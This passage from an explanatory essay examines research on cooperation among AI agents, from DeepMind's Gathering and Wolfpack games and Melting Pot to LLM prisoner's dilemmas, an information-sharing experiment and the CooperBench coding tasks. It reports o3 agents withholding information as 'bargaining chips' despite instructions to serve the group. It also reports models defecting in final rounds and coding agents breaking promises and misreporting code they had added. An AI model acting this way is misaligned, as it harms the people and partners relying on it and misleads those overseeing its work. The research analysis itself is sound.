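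Capable models can behave differently from one another in the last round, when no retaliation can follow. The prompt records the rounds, so the models don't need the memory that Rubinstein's machines would need to count them. With a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in round 20, the last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if its partner had a good reputation and only sometimes otherwise. Affonso found a sharper change in Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated more than half the time until round 9 of 10 and never in round 10.

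Models without built-in reasoning can also do this. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), where one agent has power over a shared resource, GPT-4o held back in round 11, citing the rounds still to come, then took a larger share in round 12, writing that the game was ending.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers could take one current model and vary its reasoning effort, the number of rounds and the stated goal separately. If reasoning makes a model selfish, more effort should lower contributions even when the model is told to maximise the group's total. If reasoning mainly helps a model find the best way to reach its goal, more effort should raise contributions when the model is told to maximise the group's total. When it is told to maximise its own points, more effort should then lower contributions in a single round but raise them in a long game with partners who reciprocate.

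## Language-model agents asked to share information that costs nothing to give

In a public goods game, a player loses points by contributing, so a model may defect simply because it earns more points that way. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason for defecting. Their language-model agents hold information that other agents need, and an agent that shares it keeps its own copy and loses no revenue.

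Suppose two agents each decide whether to send the other a piece of information worth b to the recipient. Each agent gets b if its partner sends and 0 otherwise, regardless of its own choice, so R = T = b and S = P = 0. Greed and fear are both zero, so this is not a social dilemma. A selfish agent is indifferent between sending and withholding, so an instruction to help the group should be enough to make it send.

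This indifference holds for a single exchange but may not hold over many rounds. A selfish agent gains by sharing if its partners send only to agents that have sent to them, but it may gain by withholding information until its demands are met if its partners tend to give in.

### Ten agents and a hundred pieces of information

Ten copies of the same model play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with ten that nobody else has. An agent always has two tasks. Each task needs four pieces drawn at random from the 100, so at the start the agent lacks 3.6 of the four on average. An agent that submits a completed task earns $10,000 and gets a new task.

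A public directory lists who holds each piece. Each agent takes one turn per round, in which it can request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks without limit. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

To find the maximum number of tasks agents could complete, the researchers ran a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. Each agent requests pieces in one round and submits in the next, so 20 rounds allow ten cycles. Ten agents completing two tasks each per cycle would finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks, and the program averaged 204.

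A group could probably do better than this, because agents can send pieces that nobody has requested, as some models did. If every agent sent its ten pieces to all the others in round 1, everyone would hold all 100 by round 2 and could submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a group total of 380. Answering requests is easy, but the best plan takes some foresight, and no model came close to it.

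### Results for eight models

Yadav and colleagues ran each model five times. The reply rate is the share of requests that received a truthful answer, and it can exceed 100 per cent when agents send pieces unasked. The submission rate is the share of tasks submitted once an agent held all four pieces.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling | Reply rate | Submission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
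| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% |
| o3 | 34.4 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% |

The paper's main example is OpenAI's o3, which completed a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model. But o3 answered a larger share of requests than GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-R1, which both completed more than twice as many tasks as o3 did. Its submission rate was much lower than theirs. Submitting a finished task earns revenue for both the agent and the group, so selfish and cooperative agents both have a reason to do it.

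Dividing o3's completed tasks by its submission rate suggests that it had about 77 tasks ready to submit. At o3-mini's submission rate, o3 would have completed about 74 of them, closing more than half the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because submitting more tasks would also have brought in new ones.

The reply rates are less reliable than the task counts. The appendix also reports lower reply rates for runs with the same settings and the same average output: 70.5 per cent rather than 94.6 for o3-mini, and 15.8 per cent rather than 77.0 for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

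### Automating requests or replies

A group may complete few tasks because its agents are unwilling to share information or because they are unable to do the work. To distinguish these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time.

- With automated requests, the system asks the listed holders for every missing piece in every round. The agents decide whether to send. This is meant to measure willingness to cooperate, since nobody has to work out what to ask for.
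- With automated replies, the system truthfully answers every request. The agents decide what to ask for and when to submit. This is meant to measure competence, since nobody can withhold anything.

The results, as shares of the ceiling, were:

| Model | Nothing automated | Automated requests | Automated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
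| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the description of a willing but incompetent agent. It did well when it only had to answer requests and submit, but badly when it had to make the requests. The researchers conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are competent but unwilling, because they came close to the ceiling when replies were automated but stayed below 20 per cent when requests were automated.

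This can't explain why o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3 when nothing was automated. The two models scored about the same on both tests, poorly on willingness and well on competence.

When requests were automated, o3-mini's task count fell from about 103 to 35, and GPT-5-mini's from 79 to 38. Automation takes work away from the agents, so it should have helped them or made no difference. A simple refusal to share wouldn't explain the drop, because an agent that refuses would do so under both conditions.

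According to the appendix, o3-mini's reply rate fell from 94.6 to 76.5 per cent with automated requests. A task needs all its pieces, so if four are missing and each request is answered independently, all four arrive 80 per cent of the time at the higher rate and 34 per cent at the lower one. But o3-mini's submission rate also fell, from 95.4 to 60.7 per cent, and unwillingness to share can't explain that. GPT-5-mini's reply rate rose from 45.4 to 65.0 per cent, while its output halved and its submission rate fell from 95.1 to 70.5 per cent.

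Yadav and colleagues' figures show that, with automated requests, agents fell short partly because they often didn't submit their tasks. This contradicts the paper's claim that any shortfall in this setting comes from withholding, delaying or altering information. Too little information also passed between agents, since o3-mini would have reached only about 28 per cent of the ceiling even if it had submitted every task it had ready. The figures don't show whether the agents chose to withhold information.

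Overload is a plausible alternative explanation. Ten agents with two tasks each lack about 72 pieces of information at the start, so each agent receives about seven requests in the first round, and the system repeats those that go unanswered. Runs with o3-mini had about 450 messages when nothing was automated and about 820 when requests were automated, estimated by multiplying messages per task by completed tasks. An agent that loses track of a long list of requests may also lose track of its own finished tasks. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 coped well with the volume.

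The test with automated replies doesn't rule this out, because it removes the job of answering requests. A model can be good at requesting and submitting but bad at working through a queue. A better test of willingness would make sending as easy as possible, for example by letting the agent answer every open request with a single action. An agent that still withheld information would be unwilling.

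### Bargaining in the agents' notes

The researchers also searched 8,807 private notes that agents wrote alongside their actions. They counted a note as "hard defection" if it contained phrases about withholding information, keeping leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found hard defection in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's. The other models had almost none.

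One o3 agent wrote that a piece worth 100 "will be a great bargaining chip". Another planned to wait for replies before sending anything, "so I can retain what I need". These plans are strange for agents told to maximise their group's total revenue, and they are the best evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose.

They also suggest that o3 misunderstood the rules. A piece's value is only a number that must be passed on correctly, and a piece with a value of 100 earns no more than one with a value of 50. Agents keep a copy of any piece they send, so they have no need to hold on to it. The printed prompt doesn't include this rule, though, and its instruction to "transfer" information could mean giving it up. Agents could have discovered that they keep a copy by checking what they still held after sending something.

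The notes don't support the same diagnosis for o3-mini. Its groups did badly in the runs searched for this analysis, averaging 27 tasks compared with 103 in the main experiment. Yet only 0.1 per cent of their notes contained hard defection, and they hardly mentioned leverage. The paper doesn't explain why the averages differ, but the notes evidently came at least partly from runs outside the main experiment.

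Notes are imperfect evidence of motives. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use them to rationalise its choices. The prompt's answer format makes this more likely, because it puts the actions before the note.

### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three changes, one at a time. The first added an explicit protocol to the prompt: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid the board that showed every agent's revenue, along with public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes. Average tasks completed were:

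| Model | No change | Protocol | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
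| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7 per cent, the largest gain in the experiment, but its output was still only about half the ceiling. Each bonus is small compared with the $10,000 for a task, but a typical early task needs 3.6 pieces of information from other agents, so its bonuses total about $3,600.

Roughly half of this gain came from o3 submitting more of the tasks it had ready, which the bonus didn't pay for, so the gain isn't simply cooperation bought by the bonus. The reply rate rose only from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent, while the submission rate rose from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent. The number of tasks ready to submit grew by about two-thirds, and the share submitted grew by about three-quarters. Quicker exchanges may have left the agents with less to keep track of, but the paper offers no explanation. Responding to the bonus doesn't prove selfishness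 either, because an agent that counted the bonus as part of the system's revenue would send more information in order to follow its instructions.

The protocol clarifies the instructions without changing any payoffs, so it should do little for a model that understands the task but is unwilling to share. Yet it doubled the output of GPT-5-mini, one of the three models classed as unwilling. Both GPT-5-mini and o3-mini improved more with the protocol than with the bonus. Only o3, the third model, improved more with the bonus.

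Several models did better when information was hidden from them, possibly because seeing the revenue board had made them compete. The change removed three things at once, so the shorter prompt could also explain the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 did 15 per cent worse with the change, but the error ranges with and without it overlap.

### Is greater capability the cause?

Yadav and colleagues measured capability by scores from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. The correlation between these scores and tasks completed was 0.16 (p = 0.71). This is slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero, although the paper's title suggests an inverse relation.

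With only eight models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction. The number of tasks completed depends on competence as well as cooperation, so even a precise correlation wouldn't show how capability affects willingness to share.

The two Gemini models are a counterexample to the pattern seen with o3 and o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more capable of the two, completed more than twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also did better with automated requests, at 99.1 per cent compared with 86.4 per cent.

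The results differ much more clearly by developer. With automated requests, the four OpenAI models reached 15 to 30 per cent of the ceiling, while the four models from other companies reached 70 to 99 per cent. Affonso likewise found that the developer was the best predictor of cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Four models in each group are too few to identify which part of OpenAI's training might be responsible.

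Reasoning doesn't separate the models here as it did in Li and Shirado's one-round dilemmas, where giving had a cost. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in those dilemmas, but it reached 70.5 per cent when sharing information cost nothing.

### Coding agents that have to fit their work together

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents write software with a partner, which is much harder than sharing a piece of information in a single action. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must each add one feature to the same program. They work on separate copies and can't see each other's feature or code, but they can exchange messages at any time. Each agent may take up to 100 actions.

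When both agents have finished, the system merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if everything passes. The features had been checked to make sure they could work together, but in 77 per cent of tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflicted when merged. As in Wolfpack, cooperation is the harder option, and neither agent gains anything if the other fails.

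For comparison, a single agent worked on both features alone. The last column gives the share of solo success that remains when agents work in pairs. It adjusts for task difficulty by comparing the solo and paired success rates across ten difficulty levels.

| Model | Success alone | Success in pairs | Share kept, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 60% |
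| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 68% |

Stronger models completed more tasks in pairs, but they didn't consistently keep a larger share of their solo success. The weakest model kept the largest share, though it started with only 41 solo successes and had 30 in pairs. Among the other four, the two strongest kept about as much as the second weakest, and MiniMax-M2 kept the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and nobody seems to have published results for the stronger models released since. Khatua and colleagues cite *The Collaboration Gap* (2026) for a similar finding: models that could solve tasks alone did worse when they had to collaborate.

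Part of the loss comes from the set-up. The solo agent knows both features and sees all the code, while each paired agent has to learn about its partner's half through messages. Human pairs would face the same handicap, but the researchers report no results for people on these tasks.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. The paper doesn't name the model. Some of this fall is expected if each added agent brings another feature that has to work. If agents fail independently, a 68.6 per cent success rate for two agents means that each succeeds about 83 per cent of the time. At that rate, three agents would all succeed 57 per cent of the time and four agents 47 per cent. The actual results were 10 and 17 percentage points lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

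Larger groups caused less trouble in the information-sharing experiment, where one agent's failure doesn't cancel another's finished task. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, the maximum number of completed tasks rose to 400. Six of the eight models completed a share of the maximum within seven percentage points of their share with ten agents. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65 to 51 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's from about 41 to 20. The paper describes a much wider collapse in submission rates, but its figures for 20 agents are completed tasks divided by 400, and it used a different measure for ten agents.

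The coding agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, but messaging did not significantly change how often any of the models succeeded. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time with or without it. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits, because agents told each other which lines they would change, but the agents were worse at agreeing on what the code should do.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts and identified the causes. In 42 per cent, an agent had been told its partner's plan but acted as if the partner weren't following it. In 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the remaining 26 per cent the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. Unlike defectors, these agents had nothing to gain from breaking their promises. Some reported that they had added code that was missing from the merged program.

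*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists remedies the researchers propose, including training that rewards coordination and ways for agents to check that a partner has kept its commitments. Making the information available may not be enough, however. In one failed task, two agents exchanged more than 3,000 words about a shared function, mostly about which lines to edit. The second agent's message gave the wrong default for a setting the first was adding, and the first never corrected it.

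## How far results from small grid worlds carry

The 2017 finding about network size rests on limited evidence. Leibo and colleagues tested two games with two players each and used a deep Q-network for every agent. They compared two network sizes and don't report how many times they repeated each training run.

The researchers note that this kind of learning is the leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, so their model covers only cooperation that arises "by habit" and not through conscious deliberation. A language model that works out the payoffs before it chooses may behave quite differently.

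Press reports in February 2017 emphasised the aggression. Business Standard introduced the Gathering result as "rather chillingly" and called the agents with larger networks "more intelligent". Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* (2017) reported that agents grew more hostile as their computational power increased. Both articles also reported the opposite result in Wolfpack, and Business Standard quoted Leibo's view that the outcome depends strongly on the environment. Readers who stopped at the Gathering result would have missed this and concluded that more intelligent AI is more aggressive.

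The articles were less accurate on the details. More hidden units give an agent more capacity, which is much narrower than intelligence. The researchers fixed how quickly apples returned and compared agents trained at different settings, but Engadget described the agents as turning on each other while the pile of fruit dwindled.

### Variation between training runs

Small differences at the start of training can determine whether agents end up cooperating. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a public goods game in which selfish play can ruin the environment. In each round, every defector adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a collapse. After a collapse, both players lose 5 points per round until the environment recovers, and the chance of recovery is 1 per cent per round.

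The researchers replaced the usual learning program with equations for its average behaviour. This removed all randomness from learning, so only the agents' starting strategies differed between runs. With discount factors between about 0.7 and 0.85, some starting strategies led to full cooperation and others to full defection. Near the boundary between these two groups, a tiny change in one agent's initial willingness to cooperate changed the outcome for both.

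Averages can hide differences between runs. Averaged over 250 random starting points, cooperation rose smoothly with the discount factor, but most individual runs ended with either very high or very low cooperation. The curves for Gathering are also averages, so a moderate rate of beam use could come from a mix of pairs that rarely used the beam and pairs that used it often.

Training can also look finished when it isn't. Two of the runs that started closest to the boundary seemed to settle after about 180 steps of learning. They barely changed for over 200 more steps, then moved to very different strategies.

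Capacity may affect how consistently agents reach an outcome without changing which outcome they tend towards. For example, in the punishment study mentioned earlier, *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, agents cooperated more consistently with 128 hidden units than with 64. The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of five, and the researchers ran each experiment 20 times. The difference was clearest when agents could punish only their own partners.

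The researchers made this comparison to choose a network for their main experiments, and preferred 128 units because the results were more consistent. They don't say whether they tuned the other settings separately for the smaller network, so some of the smaller network's inconsistency may come from settings that suited the larger network.

A difference in reliability can look like a difference in behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every training run ends with either 90 or 10 per cent cooperation, and that 70 per cent of runs with small networks reach the high level, compared with 90 per cent of runs with large ones. Average cooperation is then 66 per cent for small networks and 82 per cent for large ones. The averages differ because more of the runs with large networks succeed, even though a successful run is equally cooperative at either size.

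A few runs could easily miss this difference. With three runs of each size, the large networks would have the higher average only 53 per cent of the time, the two sizes would tie 36 per cent of the time, and the small networks would be ahead 11 per cent of the time. With 20 runs of each, the large networks would be ahead about 92 per cent of the time. Three runs is a realistic number for this field. *RPM* (2022), which tested a method for training agents to cope with unfamiliar partners, used three runs for that method and four for the methods it was compared with.

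### Changing the settings

The effect of patience shows how risky it is to generalise from two games. More patient agents, meaning those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both Gathering and Wolfpack but cooperated more in Barfuss and colleagues' game. In that game, agents always ended up defecting when the discount factor was below 0.7 and cooperating when it was above 0.85.

The timing of the rewards explains at least part of the contrast. In the public goods game, the harm from defecting comes later, so a patient agent gives it more weight. Counted from the moment of collapse, the expected penalties total about 16 points at a discount factor of 0.7 and about 32 at 0.85. In Gathering, by contrast, the reward for attacking comes later. Patient agents do not defect more in the public goods game, though someone who had seen only the two 2017 games might have expected them to.

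Cooperation also depends on what agents can observe. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents that chose partners for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent had a small deep Q-network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and could see its partner's previous move. When agents could also see which partner they were facing, the share of games in which both players cooperated fell below 30 per cent.

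Son and colleagues explain that this information let defectors single out agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see a partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent even with identities visible, and was no longer clearly different from the level without identities. The hidden layers stayed the same size throughout, so these changes came from the information the agents received and how they learned to use it.

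Cooperation also depended on which agents could meet. In another experiment, Son and colleagues matched each agent at random with one of its neighbours in a network of contacts. They built some of these networks by linking each pair of agents with a fixed probability. When that probability was above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Agents cooperated more in sparser networks, where each had fewer possible partners.

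A modest change in rewards can determine whether agents learn to cooperate. In the punishment study, the researchers tried two reward schemes for punishing a defector. One left the punisher 3 points worse off, and the other left it 2 points better off. The agents did not sustain cooperation in any experiment with the first scheme, but they learned to cooperate in every experiment with the second.

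Group size mattered less. Cooperation developed at similar rates when the same researchers varied the number of agents from 5 to 30. A result may therefore carry over to larger groups but fail after a small change in rewards, and only further experiments can show which changes matter.

### Two network sizes don't make a trend

The effect could level off or reverse in networks larger than those used in 2017. In Wolfpack, it would probably level off once wolves could coordinate reliably, because adding units would then improve coordination very little. In Gathering, it could reverse if larger networks helped victims dodge more than they helped attackers aim.

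In the toy version of Gathering described earlier, attacking pays when it succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time. The table uses invented numbers for aiming and dodging:

| Units per layer | Chance that the attacker aims well | Chance that the victim dodges | Chance of success | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 30% | 0% | 30% | No |
| 32 | 60% | 0% | 60% | Yes |
| 64 | 80% | 30% | 56% | Yes |
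| 128 | 90% | 60% | 36% | No |

A researcher who compared networks of 16 and 32 units would find that larger networks make agents more aggressive. Comparing 32 with 64 would show little difference, and comparing 32 with 128 would suggest that larger networks make agents peaceful. Each finding would be correct for the sizes tested.

In theory, the effect of greater capacity on cooperation can reverse. In a long repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end, machines of intermediate size can cooperate, but the smallest machines and those with no effective limit on size cannot.

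### Playing with strangers

An agent can also behave differently with a partner it has never met. For example, a wolf that has learned to wait beside the prey for its partner could do badly with a stranger that always hunts alone.

DeepMind built a test suite called Melting Pot to measure how agents behave with unfamiliar partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced it with 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Agents train in a game with one another, then play it with bots they have never met, without learning any further during the test. Their score is their average reward, rescaled so that the worst agent in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1.

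One of the games has sixteen players who plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster when more of the field is the same colour. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. In one scenario, four trained agents that prefer red join twelve bots that usually plant green. The four agents are too few to turn the field red, so they do better to accept a green field.

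The 2021 experiments included "prosocial" agents, which learned from the average reward of the whole group. In a version of the stag hunt, two of the three types of prosocial agent did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts, but their scores with strangers were closer to a random agent's. They had learned only to cooperate, so unfamiliar defectors could exploit them. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in language models trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

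Selfish agents did better than prosocial ones on average, but not in every game. In Clean Up, berries grow only if players spend time cleaning a polluted river instead of picking berries, and only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The bots that the agents met also earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones.

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. They trained each type of agent three times per game, up from once in the 2021 experiments. Each run lasted a billion steps, 25 times as long as training in Gathering. Even so, agents scored close to random when playing with strangers in several groups of games, including one in which players cook together.

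The ranking of the three learning algorithms also changed between the two versions, with the simplest moving from last in 2021 to first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component they added to it, which keeps learning stable when rewards differ greatly in size. The algorithm that led in 2021 already had this component. They also changed the hardware, retuned the settings and added scenarios, so they can't be sure. A technical change with no obvious connection to social behaviour may have been enough to reverse the ranking.

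A high Melting Pot score doesn't necessarily mean that agents cooperated. In a game about collecting coins, all the trained agents seemed to do well, but none had learned to cooperate. Their scores looked good because the scale runs from 0 for a random agent to 1 for the best agent, and the random agent did very badly. For example, if the random agent gets −100 points, the best agent gets 5, and two defectors get 0 each, the defectors' score is 100/105, or about 0.95. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the skilled bots.

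*Beyond the high score* (2025) examines what Melting Pot scores measure. It analyses 26 entries to a Melting Pot competition over 51 scenarios and records which of 16 demands each scenario makes on the agents. The entries' scores did not change noticeably over repeated episodes, but they differed between entries, with a mean of 1.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. These differences can't be attributed to capacity alone, because competitors can vary every part of an agent and its training.

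*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest in which entrants designed language-model agents without knowing what social situations those agents would face. Each agent had to infer what counted as cooperation as it interacted with others.

Neither version of Melting Pot tested the effect of capacity. The main parts of the agents' networks were the same size for every learning algorithm. A larger network might help an agent recognise what kind of stranger it has met, or it might fit the agent more closely to the partners it trained with.

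### What small models can establish

Despite these limits, small models let researchers change one feature of an agent at a time, which comparisons between commercial language models rarely allow. Barfuss, Leibo and colleagues argue for models simple enough to analyse mathematically, because large simulations of learning agents take a lot of computing power, involve randomness and are hard to interpret. With a small model, researchers can try hundreds of starting points and find where the outcome changes suddenly from defection to cooperation. Barfuss and colleagues think such changes very probably occur in large systems too, but they list the conditions for them as an open question.

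Leibo and colleagues defended their games against the opposite complaint, that they were more complicated than necessary. They agreed that a more realistic model isn't worth having if it leads to the same conclusions as a simpler one, but argued that their games were worthwhile because payoff matrices alone would not have predicted the effects of network size.

Small models also need little enough computation to run many times. A thorough repeat of the network-size experiment could use both games, five network sizes, three learning algorithms and 20 runs of each combination. At 40 million steps per run, the 600 runs would take 24 billion steps. By comparison, training a single type of agent on all 21 games in the first version of Melting Pot took 21 billion steps. Testing several levels of apple scarcity and several group bonuses would multiply the number of runs, but a researcher could start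 with one of each.

A result from a small grid world can also refute a universal claim. The claim that more capable agents always defect more covers every game and every kind of capability, so a single exception refutes it, however artificial the game. If capacity counts as capability, Wolfpack is an exception to that claim, and Gathering is an exception to the claim that more capable agents always cooperate more.

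The exceptions don't have to be typical, as long as they are real. Even if the Wolfpack result were a fluke of a few training runs, there would still be others. In Weng and Lee's grid of 900 agents, for example, larger networks led to more cooperation when the agents explored little.

Predicting what will happen in a new game is much harder because it requires a general rule, and many rules can fit two results. Leibo and colleagues propose that greater capacity favours whichever option is harder to learn. But Gathering and Wolfpack also differ in how they reward agents. In Gathering, the agents compete for the same apples, while in Wolfpack they can both be rewarded for the same capture. Another possible rule, which fits both results equally well, is that greater capacity increases defection when agents compete for rewards and cooperation when they can share them.

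The two rules would make opposite predictions about a third game in which agents compete for apples, the beam aims automatically, and apples return only if the agents harvest them in a complicated sequence. Cooperation would be the harder option, so Leibo and colleagues' rule predicts that larger networks would cooperate more, while the rule about competition predicts that they would defect more.

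Even if Leibo and colleagues' rule is correct, predicting what agents will do also requires knowing whether the harder option is worthwhile and whether they can already carry it out. Knowing only that tagging is harder than collecting apples, one could not predict which of the four network sizes in the table would produce agents that attack.
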